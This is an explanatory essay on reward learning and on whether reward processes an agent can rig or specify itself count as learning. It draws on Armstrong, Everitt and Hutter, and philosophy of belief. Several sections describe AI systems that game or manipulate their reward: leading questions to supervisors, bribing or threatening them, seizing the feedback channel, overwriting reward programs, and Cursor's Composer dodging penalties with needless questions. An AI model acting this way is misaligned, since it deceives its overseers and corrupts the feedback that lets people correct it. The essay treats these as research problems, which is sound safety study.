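# Whether reward processes the agent can manipulate or specify itself count as learning

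## Reward functions and how an agent comes to have one

Reward learning is a family of methods in artificial intelligence by which a system works out its goal from people's answers, ratings or behaviour, instead of starting with a goal fixed by a programmer. Researchers turned to these methods because people find it hard to write down what they want in a form a machine can follow. But if a system can influence the people who supply its goal, or can write the goal itself, it is unclear whether it has learned that goal or chosen it.

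*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes a robot that depends on its human supervisor to tell it what to make, and that can make paper clips more easily than pencils. The robot phrases its question so that the supervisor is very likely to answer "paper clips", gets that answer and starts work. The supervisor would probably have said the same thing even if they wanted pencils, so the answer carries almost no information about what they want. Everitt and Hutter add that a more intelligent reward predictor, the part of the system that turns answers into a goal, would have discounted the answer because only one was plausible.

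Leading questions are one of many ways an agent could influence the answers it receives. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that an agent with a good model of the people around it could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or use words they understand differently. It could also bribe or threaten them. At the extreme, it could take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

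### Policies, rewards and the number that arrives

The usual vocabulary for such cases comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical score. An agent alternates between taking actions and receiving observations, and its history is the record of both so far. The environment is whatever produces the observations. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given the history.

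A reward function is a rule that assigns each course of events a number for how well it meets the agent's goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a map from complete histories to real numbers. In many other papers, the agent receives a reward at every step and the total is the sum of these rewards. This difference does not affect the arguments here. In both versions, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total.

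*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The reward at each moment is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish three things that "the reward" can mean: the reward function the user intends, the reward function the designers have implemented (typically a program on a nearby computer), and the observed reward, which is the number that reaches the agent. If a programmer mixes up diamonds and rocks, the program rewards rocks, though the user still wants diamonds. If the agent breaks into the computer and overwrites the program's output, it can receive a reward of a million while the goal area is empty, even though the implemented function still assigns zero to an empty area. An ordinary reinforcement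 learning agent maximises the observed reward, so when that number doesn't match the user's intention, the agent may do something the user didn't want.

### Learning from a reward and learning a reward

In this field, "learning" refers to two different activities. One is getting better at earning a reward that is already settled. A program that learns an Atari video game is given the game's score and finds out over many rounds which joystick movements raise it. Nothing the program does changes how the game is scored. The other activity is finding out what the reward should be. Most real tasks, such as answering someone's email, come without a score, and the only source for one is the person who wants the task done. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) calls finding the reward learning the "What?" and getting better at earning it learning the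 "How?".

When an agent's reward function is fixed, we can measure how much the agent has learned by how much reward it receives. This doesn't work while the agent is still acquiring its reward function. A robot that settles on paper clips as its goal will receive more reward than one that settles on pencils, simply because paper clips are the easier goal, but the amount of reward doesn't show which goal the supervisor wanted.

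Armstrong gives a further reason for treating goals separately from ordinary facts. An agent learning the boiling point of water need not care what the answer is. An agent learning its values must already have some, since without any it would have no motivation to act or to learn. Its present values therefore affect how willing it is to adopt new ones and whether it tries to steer the process. The doubt about whether a goal is learned or chosen arises when an agent is learning a reward, not when it is learning a fact.

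### Where reward functions come from

The oldest way to give an agent a reward function is to write one by hand. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to designing the scoring system of a game. In their account, the designer usually starts with a simple stand-in for what the user wants and runs the agent on it. The agent finds some easy behaviour that scores well but that nobody intended, so the designer adds a clause to the rule and tries again.

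Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, takes a person's demonstrations and infers a reward function that would explain them. This requires an assumption about how people's actions relate to their wishes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) notes that the usual assumption is that the person acts almost optimally, with some random slips. Under that assumption, a commuter who takes a slow road home out of habit will appear to prefer that road.

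Ratings are the third common source. People score the agent's outputs or say which of two they prefer, and engineers train a network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model then supplies the reward while the agent trains. Leike and colleagues consider this useful because, for many tasks, a person can judge a result without knowing how to produce it. Chatbot developers use ratings alongside other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training process that weighs several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For one update of GPT-4o, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

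The choice of source matters because different sources can give different evidence about the same people. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from 1,396 people who had reported how much seven qualities of an AI answer mattered to them and had then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Their stated priorities did little to predict which concrete features raised their ratings. Their written comments were more informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight when they rated. Training on the questionnaire and training on the ratings could therefore produce different reward functions for the same user, without any manipulation by the agent.

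### Learning and acting at the same time

Much of the research on inferring rewards has two stages. Someone gathers the evidence and settles the reward function before a system acts on it. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) observes that in such work the needs of the second stage do not inform the first. If an engineer asked the supervisor last week and typed in the answer, "pencils", the robot can no longer gain anything by rewording the question.

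When an agent acts before its reward function is settled, the human's feedback becomes an optimisation target, as Armstrong and colleagues put it. Such an agent scores a policy by considering every complete history the policy might produce and every reward function it might end up with. For each pair, it multiplies the probability of the history under that policy, the probability of ending up with that reward function given the history, and the reward that function assigns to the history. It then adds up the products. A policy can raise this total by bringing about events that score well on the reward function the agent would have had anyway, or by bringing about a history that leaves the agent with a reward function that is easier to satisfy, and both gains count equally.

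To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the robot has time to make either ten paper clips or three pencils, and earns one point for each item of the kind its supervisor names. It thinks both answers are equally likely if it asks a neutral question, so it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 points. A leading question gets the answer "paper clips" nine times in ten, which raises the expected score to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3. The robot therefore prefers the leading question by 2.8 points, although the supervisor's wishes are the same in both cases. This gain depends on the robot taking the answer at face value. If the process allowed for the wording of the question, most of the 2.8 points would disappear.

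Allowing for how a person words a wish helps less when the agent changes the wish itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her assistant to keep her eating healthily and to refuse later requests for junk food. The assistant's developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, soothing worries about health produced more satisfaction than encouraging good habits, so the assistant soothes Alice, and she ends up content. All her reports are sincere, but the Alice who made the first request might have been horrified by the result, and it is hard to say which of her preferences the assistant should have learned.

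Finishing the reward model before training the agent causes problems of its own. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's performance according to the reward model rose, while its actual game score fell sharply. The agent had found flaws in the reward model, and there was no further human feedback to correct them. Leike and colleagues therefore propose that users keep training the reward model while the agent learns. Carroll and colleagues raise a different worry about frozen rewards, using the example of a therapy chatbot trained on what a user named Charlie approves of today. If Charlie now endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

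Designers therefore have good reasons to let people keep correcting a system while it is in use, but this also gives the system a way to influence the corrections. The company Cursor already does something close to this. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding assistant, Composer, on users' reactions, with a new version as often as every five hours. Engineers write the rule that converts reactions into reward, so Composer does not set its own goal. Still, at one point it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the rule did not penalise it for code it had not written. A system trying to find out what its user wants should ask questions, but Composer had come to ask more of them because they avoided a penalty. Edits would have become much rarer if the engineers had not noticed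 and changed the rule.

Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward, so Composer could have developed a habit of gaming the feedback without planning to. Composer learns in batches, version by version, whereas Everitt and colleagues model an agent that learns continuously while deployed. They expect many of their results to apply in some form to training in separate phases, but leave the details open.

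### A neutral name for the process

These cases involve three distinct problems. Feedback is manipulated when the agent's behavior influences the answers, ratings or wishes that determine its reward function. A reward is self-specified when the agent's own output determines its content. For example, Everitt and Hutter imagine a city-management system that discovers it can send itself the approvals of its actions that are supposed to come from citizens. Feedback is misspecified when the designer has misjudged what it shows about people's goals, so that even honest, uninfluenced answers mislead the agent.

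In 2015, Armstrong raised the question of whether a process with such problems should be called learning. Daniel Dewey and others had already proposed that machines could learn values much as they learn facts. Armstrong called such machines "value selecting agents" and mentioned the more common term, value learning, only in a footnote. He described a failure he called motivated value selection, in which an agent uses its current values to influence which values it will have next.

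Armstrong returned to the subject in 2020 with Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of the AI laboratory DeepMind, using different terms. They defined a "reward-function learning process" as any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions once the history is complete. They acknowledged that this definition is very broad, and wrote that one process that fits it is "not really a 'learning' process at all", because the agent in effect picks its own reward function. They also set out formal conditions for a better-behaved process. Roughly, a process is unriggable if the agent cannot shift the conclusion it should expect on average. The stricter condition, uninfluenceability, requires that the conclusion depend only on facts that the agent's actions do not affect.

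"Selection" suggests that the agent chose its goal, and "learning" suggests that it discovered something that was there to be found. A more neutral term is "reward acquisition process", meaning any rule that determines which reward function the agent has, given its history. A hand-written reward is the limiting case, since the rule returns the same function whatever happens. The term covers the robot that asks a leading question, a robot that asks a neutral one, and an agent that writes down a reward and then adopts it. It leaves open which of them, if any, has learned something.

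## Definitions of learning, and three cases to test them on

Whether a reward acquisition process counts as learning depends partly on what "learning" means, and researchers have never agreed on a definition. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, point to a survey that lists more than 50 definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science. Several handbooks on learning no longer define it. The four definitions that matter most here come from machine learning, psychology, everyday English and probability theory. Three cases about a coin are enough to distinguish them. A coin is convenient because nobody doubts that there is a fact about which side is up.

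### A coin under a cup

Someone tosses a fair coin and covers it with a cup before anyone can see how it landed. At noon, an agent has to say which side is facing up. The coin stands in for the supervisor in the paper clip example. Heads means "make paper clips", tails means "make pencils", and the agent will act on its answer.

In the first case, the agent lifts the cup and looks.

In the second case, a lever is next to the cup. Pulling it turns the coin over if tails is up and does nothing if heads is up. The agent pulls the lever, lifts the cup and sees heads.

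In the third case, the agent writes "heads" on a piece of paper and takes that as the answer, without touching the cup or the coin.

Pulling the lever guarantees heads. An agent that turned the coin over without checking which side was up would also be interfering with it, but heads and tails would still be equally likely, and the agent would still need to look afterwards. The question is also about the coin at noon, not about the toss. Once the agent has pulled the lever, looking at the coin gives no information about how it landed, much as the answer to the robot's leading question gave almost none about what the supervisor wanted.

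### Getting better at a task

The best-known definition in machine learning comes from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997). A program learns from experience E, relative to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at those tasks, "as measured by P, improves with experience E" (quoted in *Definitions of Machine Learning*, a lesson from Imperial College London). In Mitchell's main example, the task is playing checkers, the measure is the percentage of games won, and the experience is practice games (*Mitchell ML Chapter 01*, a set of notes on the book).

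For the coin, the task is to say which side is up at noon, and a natural measure is the share of right answers over many tosses. An agent that has to guess is right half the time, while one that looks is right every time. Looking counts as learning because it causes this improvement. Mitchell's example involves many games of practice, but the definition allows an experience as short as a glance.

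An agent with the lever is also right every time, even if it never lifts the cup. Suppose it plays many rounds and discovers that "heads" is always correct after it pulls the lever. Its score rises from 50% to 100% with experience, so it has learned by Mitchell's definition. That seems a fair description, as long as we specify that it has learned how to score well.

If P compares the third agent's answers with the coin, writing "heads" on paper leaves the score at 50%, so the agent has not learned anything. But if the agent can set P itself, it can compare its answers with the paper instead and score 100%. An agent that sets P can make any change in its behaviour count as learning. Suppose it behaves one way on Monday and another way on Tuesday. A measure that gives 0 to Monday's behaviour and 1 to Tuesday's makes the change an improvement, even if the agent forgot most of what it knew in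 between.

This problem doesn't come up in checkers, because the programmer picks the measure of performance and the program can't influence it. But a reward function is itself a measure of performance, so the amount of reward could not show whether the robot had settled on the right goal. Someone would have to supply a second measure that the robot doesn't control, such as agreement with what the supervisor wants.

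### Changing in response to the environment

In *What is learning?* (2013), De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors define learning as any change in an organism's behaviour that results from "regularities in the environment". Their definition includes no measure of success, so the change doesn't have to be an improvement.

They use these terms broadly. Behaviour covers every observable response, including lever presses, electrical activity in the brain, and conscious thoughts, which only the organism itself can observe. A regularity is anything more than one stimulus at one moment, such as the same stimulus on several occasions or two stimuli together once. This excludes reactions such as jumping at a loud bang. The regularity also has to cause the change. Newborn babies, for example, close their hand when something touches the palm, and this reflex later disappears. The baby has learned if the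 reflex disappears because people have touched the palm many times, but not if it would have disappeared anyway as the brain matured. In principle, an experimenter could tell which by varying how often they touch the palm.

Looking at the coin fits this definition with a little interpretation. The agent's answer changes from a guess to "heads", and the change depends on which side is up. The glimpse involves more than a single stimulus at a single moment, because the agent lifts the cup and then sees the coin, and De Houwer and colleagues allow for learning in one trial. They also point out that a single spoken instruction can change what someone does only because that person has a long history with language. An agent's history with coins could play the same role.

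Pulling the lever fits more easily. De Houwer and colleagues treat an organism's own behaviour as part of its environment, and they give a lever press followed by food as an example of a regularity. A lever pull followed by heads has the same form.

Oddly, writing seems to fit the definition too. The agent writes a word, reads it and changes its answer. If someone swapped the paper for one with "tails" on it, the agent would answer "tails", so its answer depends on something in its surroundings. The only unusual feature is that the agent wrote the word itself, which the definition allows.

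There are two ways to resist this conclusion. The first is to separate learning from programming. *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups* (De Houwer and Hughes, 2023) extends the definition to machines and makes this distinction, and an agent that writes down its own answer and then obeys it is arguably programming itself. The second is to ask where the information came from. Lövdén and colleagues propose that learning is a system's processing of information from its environment in a way that changes the system's properties, what it could do and how it reacts to that information. They consider whether one part of a system could learn from another, as when a person reaches a new conclusion by thinking, and mention the objection that even then the raw material originally came from outside. The word on the paper contains no outside information about the coin, so on their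 definition it is hard to see what the third agent could have learned about it.

Lövdén and colleagues refer to what a system could do as well as what it does, because learning may have no visible effect at first. De Houwer and colleagues cite a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik in which exploring a maze without food had no apparent effect on behaviour at the time, but made it easier to learn where the food was once the experimenters added some. An agent could similarly acquire a goal that observers couldn't detect until the agent had a chance to act on it. The second agent still passes under both definitions, because it sees the coin and responds to it.

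### Finding out and deciding

In everyday English, a person can learn that a shop is shut only if it is shut, though they can believe it is shut when it is open. Linguists call verbs like "learn" factive. Under the third definition, too, one can learn that something is so only if it is true. Machine learning researchers often use "learn" more loosely, and say that a network has "learned" a pattern that doesn't hold outside its training data.

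The first agent passes because it says "heads" only when the coin shows heads. The third agent fails half the time, when the coin shows tails. The rest of the time its answer is true only by luck, and most people would not call a lucky guess learning. So on this definition, truth is necessary for learning but not sufficient.

The second agent's answer is true every time, and not by luck. But it would be strange to say that the agent found out that the coin was heads up, since it had arranged this and knew it before lifting the cup. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called this kind of knowledge practical knowledge, which is what people know about their own intentional actions because they are the ones doing them. In her best-known example, a man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may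 end up containing the same words. But if the detective's list doesn't match what the man bought, the mistake is in the list, whereas if the man's own list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought, unless he simply couldn't get something.

The first agent, like the detective, should change its answer if it says "heads" and the coin shows tails. If the second agent lifts the cup and sees tails, the lever must have stuck, and it will pull again, like the shopper correcting what is in the cart. Both agents end up knowing that the coin is heads up, but only the first discovered it.

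People can still learn about things they have caused. A cook who salts a soup and then tastes it may well learn that it is too salty. She caused the saltiness, but she had not decided how salty the soup would be. Finding out differs from deciding in whether the agent's own choice had already settled the matter.

Writing something down sometimes makes it true. When the chair of a committee writes "Tuesday" in the diary, the next meeting is on Tuesday, and nobody would say that the chair learned this by reading the diary. Similarly, if an agent's instructions are to pursue whatever goal is on the paper, writing "heads" makes "heads" the right answer, and the agent has decided on its goal rather than learned it. The agent can get the goal wrong only if there is a fact that the paper could fail to match. The coin toss provides such a fact, but it is disputed whether human values do.

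### Expecting to change one's mind

The fourth definition concerns degrees of belief. A Bayesian agent gives each claim a probability. When evidence arrives, it moves to the probability it had already given the claim on the assumption of that evidence, a step that philosophers call conditionalization. Let H be the claim that heads is up at noon, and let E be some evidence that the agent may or may not get. Probability theory then requires that

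P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E),

where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. On the left is the agent's present belief. On the right is the average of the beliefs it might have after looking, weighted by how likely each one is. The rule that the two sides must match is conservation of expected evidence. A single result can still move the agent's belief a long way. The rule only means that the agent can't expect in advance to move in one particular direction. On the Bayesian definition, a change of belief is learning only if it comes from a process that respects this rule.

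An agent about to look at the coin expects to become certain of heads or certain of tails, with equal chances. Its expected later belief in heads is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, the same as its current belief. An agent that is going to set the coin to heads also starts at ½, because the toss was fair, but it is sure to see heads, so its expected later belief is 1. An agent that writes "heads" and then believes the paper can also expect to end up at 1, so only looking passes the test.

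### Evidence, brainwashing and drugs

Philosophers use a close relative of this rule to tell learning apart from other ways of changing one's mind. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) defends a principle he calls reflection: a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they think they might hold later. He derives from this that, for someone with exact probabilities, the present probability must equal the average of the expected later ones.

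Van Fraassen's main illustration is a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the six o'clock news and updates the figure overnight by following a manual. Someone reads the manual and works out that, whatever data come in, the morning forecast will be below 20%. The procedure is clearly flawed, because the forecaster could have known in the evening that his forecast would fall, so the evening forecast was not the best he could have given. Agents that always conditionalize avoid this flaw automatically. Van Fraassen doesn't think rational people must always conditionalize, and offers reflection as a weaker requirement.

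An agent's expected future belief can equal its current belief even when the agent learns nothing. Suppose the third agent rolls a die before it writes, puts down "heads" for an even number and "tails" for an odd one, and then believes the paper. Like the agent that looks, it expects to become certain of heads half the time and certain of tails half the time. Its average stays at one half, but it knows nothing more about the coin. *In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger, 2013) lists three versions of the principle, and one is strict enough to exclude this case. It requires the agent's current belief in a claim, conditional on later believing it to degree r, to be r. The agent with the die fails this requirement, because the chance of heads is still one half given that the die will make it certain of heads. Conservation of expected evidence is therefore at most a necessary condition for learning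 about the coin.

The best-known objections to reflection involve people who expect something other than evidence to change their minds. Ulysses believes that steering towards the rocks would be a disaster, but he knows that he will believe the opposite once he hears the Sirens. Christensen (1991) imagined a drug that convinces anyone who takes it that they can fly. Someone about to take it has no reason to believe that they will be able to fly. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes following the principle as treating your future self as an expert, but a person on this drug is not an expert on whether they can fly.

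Van Fraassen replies that some states of mind don't contain opinions at all. What a person repeats under hypnosis or torture, for example, is not what they think. He adds that in less extreme cases, people who know about an influence can allow for it. He imagines a scientist who discovers that belief in materialism is due to a dietary deficiency, and that her own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. She should answer that, now that she knows, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons. The more intelligent reward predictor that Everitt and Hutter describe does something similar when it discounts an answer to a leading question. If the deficiency is too strong for the scientist to correct for, van Fraassen returns to his first point and says that she will no longer have considered opinions on the subject.

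A sceptic might object that this defence protects the principle too easily, since it removes every awkward case by refusing to call the result an opinion. Huttegger's version is more modest and more useful for defining learning. On his account, Ulysses doesn't have to change what he believes now, because the mismatch between his present and future beliefs correctly indicates that he doesn't regard the coming change as rational. Huttegger adds that the philosopher Brian Skyrms similarly took reflection to pick out cases of genuine learning. On this reading, Christensen's drug is no longer a counterexample, because the change in the person's beliefs violates reflection and nobody would say that they had learned they could fly.

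Forgetting also leads to violations, though less dramatic ones. Huttegger accepts that tolerating some forgetting can be sensible because perfect memory would require too many resources. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) keeps the original principle for learning and other favourable changes of belief, and adds a second, backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable ones.

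### Would the agent want to bet on it?

We can also draw this line by looking at how an experience is expected to affect decisions. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms discusses a theorem that agents who learn by conditionalization never expect, before they get the information, that deciding with it will have lower value than deciding without it. In a 2014 talk, *Learning Experiences, Expected Inaccuracy, and the Value of Knowledge*, Huttegger turned this into a test. Roughly, an experience is not genuine learning if the person can foresee that it will lead them to make worse decisions than they could have made before.

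To apply the test to the coin, suppose a ticket costs 90 cents and pays a dollar if heads is up at noon. An agent that knows only that the toss was fair values the ticket at 50 cents and won't buy it. An agent that is going to look will buy it only if it sees heads, so it expects to gain 10 cents half the time, or 5 cents on average. The agent that writes "heads" on paper will become certain of heads and buy the ticket every time, for an average loss of 40 cents. It can predict this loss before it writes, so the writing fails the test.

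The agent with the lever also buys the ticket every time, but it always makes 10 cents, so by this standard it did nothing wrong. The drug and the Sirens damage the person who holds the beliefs, whereas the lever leaves the agent's judgement intact and changes the thing the belief is about. A test for foreseeable mistakes won't detect this, because the agent makes none.

### An agent's own choices

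The same difficulty affects the earlier calculation, in which the agent with the lever started at 0.5 and expected to reach 1. If it already knew that it would pull the lever, it should have started out certain of heads. Its expected later belief would then equal its present one, and conservation of expected evidence would hold. If it instead thought there was a 40% chance that it would pull the lever and that it would otherwise just look, its starting probability of heads should be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is also its expected later belief. An agent that can predict its own behaviour will satisfy the rule however much it interferes with the coin.

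Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi, deny that an agent can have probabilities for its own acts while it is still deciding what to do. If they are right, the rule has a different problem. The chance that heads will be up at noon depends on a choice the agent hasn't made, so the agent has no present probability to compare with the later ones.

One reply is to apply the rule to each policy separately, taking the policy as given and working out the average belief it leads to. This requires no probabilities for the agent's acts. It does require a common starting belief, because if we compared each policy only with the forecast of an agent already committed to it, the lever would pass again. For the coin, the starting belief is one half, from the fair toss. Without the lever, looking and leaving the cup alone both give an average of one half. With the lever, a pull gives an average of 1, which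 violates the rule.

Under this version, whether a process counts as learning depends on what the agent could have done as well as what it did. An agent that takes the coin's position at noon as its answer fails if the lever is within reach, because it could have steered that answer, even if it only looks. The agent that rolls a die before writing also fails, because it could have written anything. Armstrong and colleagues define an unriggable process using this policy-by-policy form, applied to reward functions instead of beliefs.

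The table applies the four definitions to the three cases. In the first row, P is agreement with the coin. In the last row, the Bayesian rule applies to each policy separately, and a lever is available only in the second case.

| Definition | Looks at the coin | Turns it heads up, then looks | Writes "heads" on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Learning | Learning, but only how to score well | Not learning, unless the agent sets P |
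| Functional | Learning | Learning | Learning, if the agent's own writing counts as part of its environment |
| Factive | Learning | True, but decided and not found out | Not learning |
| Bayesian | Learning | Not learning | Not learning |

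## Riggable processes: when the agent can shift what it will conclude

Suppose a child asks one of its parents which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. If the child knows its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues use this example to extend the policy-by-policy version of conservation of expected evidence from beliefs to reward functions.

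### The formalism

The agent acts and observes for a fixed number of rounds, which produces a complete history, h. It follows a policy, π, but doesn't know which environment it is in. It starts with a prior, ξ, which assigns a probability to each possible environment, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in. The policy and the prior determine the probability of each complete history, P(h | π, ξ).

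The reward acquisition process, ρ, then gives the probability of each reward function after each complete history, P(R | h, ρ).

We can average reward functions because they assign numbers to histories. Half of one function plus half of another is a third function, which gives each history the mean of the two scores. An agent that might end up with several different reward functions therefore has an expected reward function, which is

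E(π) = Σ P(h | π, ξ) × P(R | h, ρ) × R,

where the sum runs over every complete history and every reward function. The process is unriggable if E(π) is the same for all policies. This must also hold partway through, so that whatever has happened so far, no choice of what to do next changes the average. If any choice does change it, the process is riggable.

In an unriggable process, the expected reward function is a martingale, which in probability theory means a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The savings of a gambler who makes only fair bets are a martingale. Each bet moves the savings up or down, but the expected change is zero however the gambler bets. Similarly, an agent in an unriggable process can become certain of one reward function or another, but it can't expect to move towards a particular one.

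### Asking a parent

The simplest version of the career example has a single round. The child asks the mother or the father, hears "banker" or "doctor", and adopts the corresponding reward function. Banking is easier to do well in, so the banker function gives 10 points and the doctor function gives 1, whichever parent the child asked.

Suppose first that the child considers all four combinations of its parents' answers equally likely. Whichever parent it asks, it has an even chance of each career. The expected reward function is an equal blend of the two careers' reward functions in both cases, so the process is unriggable. The child expects 5.5 points whatever it does.

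Suppose the child is certain that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". The process is riggable because the child can choose between the banker function and the doctor function by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this "not really a 'learning' process at all".

In both cases the child's rule is to do what the parent says, and only its knowledge of its parents differs. Whether a process is riggable therefore depends on the prior, and an agent that understands people well may be able to rig a process that a less informed agent could not. Rigging also comes in degrees. If the mother would say "banker" with a probability of 70% and the father with a probability of 40%, the child expects 7.3 points from asking her and 4.6 from asking him. The child can't choose its career outright, but it can improve its odds of getting the easier one by asking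 its mother.

A process can be riggable even if it looks careful. In *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), Armstrong imagines an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. The AI investigates until it is certain which guard is honest, asks him, and takes his answer as the truth. Suppose death would be easier to provide, but the AI is almost certain that the guard in red is the honest one and expects him to say "cake". The AI can stop investigating just short of certainty to avoid committing to cake. If it is powerful enough, it can also take control of the guard and make him say "death".

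### Why a riggable process might not be learning

The verdict on the child rests on a short argument:

1. Learning conserves expected evidence.
2. Riggable processes do not conserve expected evidence.
3. Therefore, riggable processes are not learning.

A theorem in Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024) supports the first premise. When an agent might move from its present belief to any of a set of later beliefs, we can represent the move as a response to learning some proposition if and only if the present belief is a weighted average of the later ones. The proposition may be one the agent couldn't put into words. If the present belief isn't such an average, no evidence could account for the change. Huttegger extends this to two sets of later beliefs with the same starting belief. Evidence could account for both moves only if the starting belief is a weighted average of each set.

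The child's two policies produce two such sets. Asking the mother always ends in certainty about "banker", and asking the father always ends in certainty about "doctor". No single starting belief can be an average of each set, so the two policies can't both count as learning from the same starting belief.

But Huttegger's condition is easier to satisfy than unriggability, because the weights can be any numbers that add up to one and don't have to match how often the agent expects each result. For example, the robot's leading question gets the answer "paper clips" nine times in ten, but the robot could still end up certain of either paper clips or pencils, just as it could after a neutral question. A starting belief of one half therefore satisfies the condition for both questions. The process is still riggable, because the leading question raises the robot's average final belief in paper clips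 from 0.5 to 0.9.

Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, defends something close to the first premise for human inquiry. Someone who wants to believe that their colleagues like them might ask only the people most likely to say so. Salow argues that this can't work if the person is clear-sighted about what they are doing. He compares them to a juror who knows in advance that the prosecution will present only incriminating facts. Those facts should count against the defendant only if they are worse than the juror expected. In the same way, people who fish for compliments should give them less weight, and be more worried if they get none.

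Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if the inquirer can expect it to increase their evidence's support for the claim. He concludes that nobody can knowingly set up such an inquiry. On this account, the mother's answer gives the child no evidence, since the child knew what she would say. The answer changes the child's reward function only because the process takes it at face value.

But Salow sets aside cases where a person's actions are evidence for the claim, and these cases show that the first premise is too broad. Someone who decides to smoke should expect a higher probability of lung cancer than if they had decided not to. They can still learn from a scan whether they have it, just as the cook could learn that she had oversalted her soup.

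The premise is more plausible if we restrict it to facts that the agent's choices don't affect. The restricted premise applies to the leading question, because the robot's choices don't affect what the supervisor wanted before the robot spoke. The child's case is harder because the example includes two parents' opinions but no further fact about which career is right, so it is unclear what the child would be learning about if it didn't rig the process. The child may also learn something while rigging. If its mother might have said either "banker" or "doctor", the child finds out what she thinks, even though it chose to make her opinion the one that counts.

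The second premise faces the same difficulty as in the lever case. A child that has already decided to ask its mother can believe from the start that it should be a banker, and her answer then doesn't change its belief. To rule this out, *Reward function learning* (Armstrong, 2018) defines a process as unriggable only if the agent's current belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later and doesn't depend on its policy. For a riggable process, we can choose earlier beliefs that satisfy either condition alone, but not both.

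The formal definition doesn't depend on what the agent believed at the start, because it compares policies with one another. If "conserves expected evidence" means having the same average under every policy, then the second premise is true by definition. The argument then depends entirely on the first premise, and it shows that an agent in a riggable process isn't simply learning a fact that its choices don't affect.

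### Giving up reward for certain

Another objection to riggable processes is practical and doesn't depend on the meaning of "learning". An agent in such a process may choose an action that is worse than an available alternative by every reward function it could end up with.

Suppose the child loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career it ends up with, and is again certain of both parents' answers. The table shows how each reward function scores the two choices. The scores the child would actually receive are in bold.

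| Choice | Banker function | Doctor function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother, who says "banker" | **9** | 0 |
| Ask the father, who says "doctor" | 10 | **1** |

Asking the father scores one point higher under both functions. But the child's choice also determines which function it will have, so it compares 9 with 1 and asks its mother. It would do so for any penalty below nine points.

A reader of Armstrong's post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* suggested a more concrete version. An assistant can give a person heroin or ask them first, and its designers have made sure that any reward function it adopts scores asking two points higher. If the assistant gives the heroin, it sees the person's ecstasy and adopts a function that gives 5 points for giving heroin and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person says no, and it adopts a function that gives −1 for giving heroin and 1 for asking.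 The assistant therefore gives the heroin, because it gets 5 points instead of 1, even though both functions score asking higher.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy "sacrifices reward with certainty" if another policy is sure to do better from some point on, by every reward function that the process could produce. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. For each reward function, we can pick a threshold that the better policy always beats and the worse one never reaches. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same expected reward function, so the average threshold is the same for both. The better policy's expected score is above this average and the worse policy's is below it, so the worse policy can't be the best one available.

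A riggable process doesn't always lead to a sacrifice. If both careers were worth 10 points, the child would avoid the penalty by asking its father. An earlier post, *Rigged reward learning*, explains that an agent has no incentive to rig if it expects the same score however likely each reward function is.

By the main theorem, a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces each reward function with another while keeping the rule that determines which history leads to which label. It must also preserve blends, so that an equal blend of two functions becomes an equal blend of their replacements.

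To prove this, Armstrong and colleagues find the last point at which two actions, a and b, lead to different expected reward functions. They choose replacement reward functions that all score b one point higher than a, and that give 0 to any history in which the agent takes neither action at that point. They set the remaining values so that the function the agent expects after a gives 1 to a and 2 to b, while the function it expects after b gives −1 to a and 0 to b. The agent compares the 1 it would get from a with the 0 it would get from b, and takes a, even though every replacement function scores b higher. An unriggable process stays unriggable however it is relabelled, so it never has this problem.

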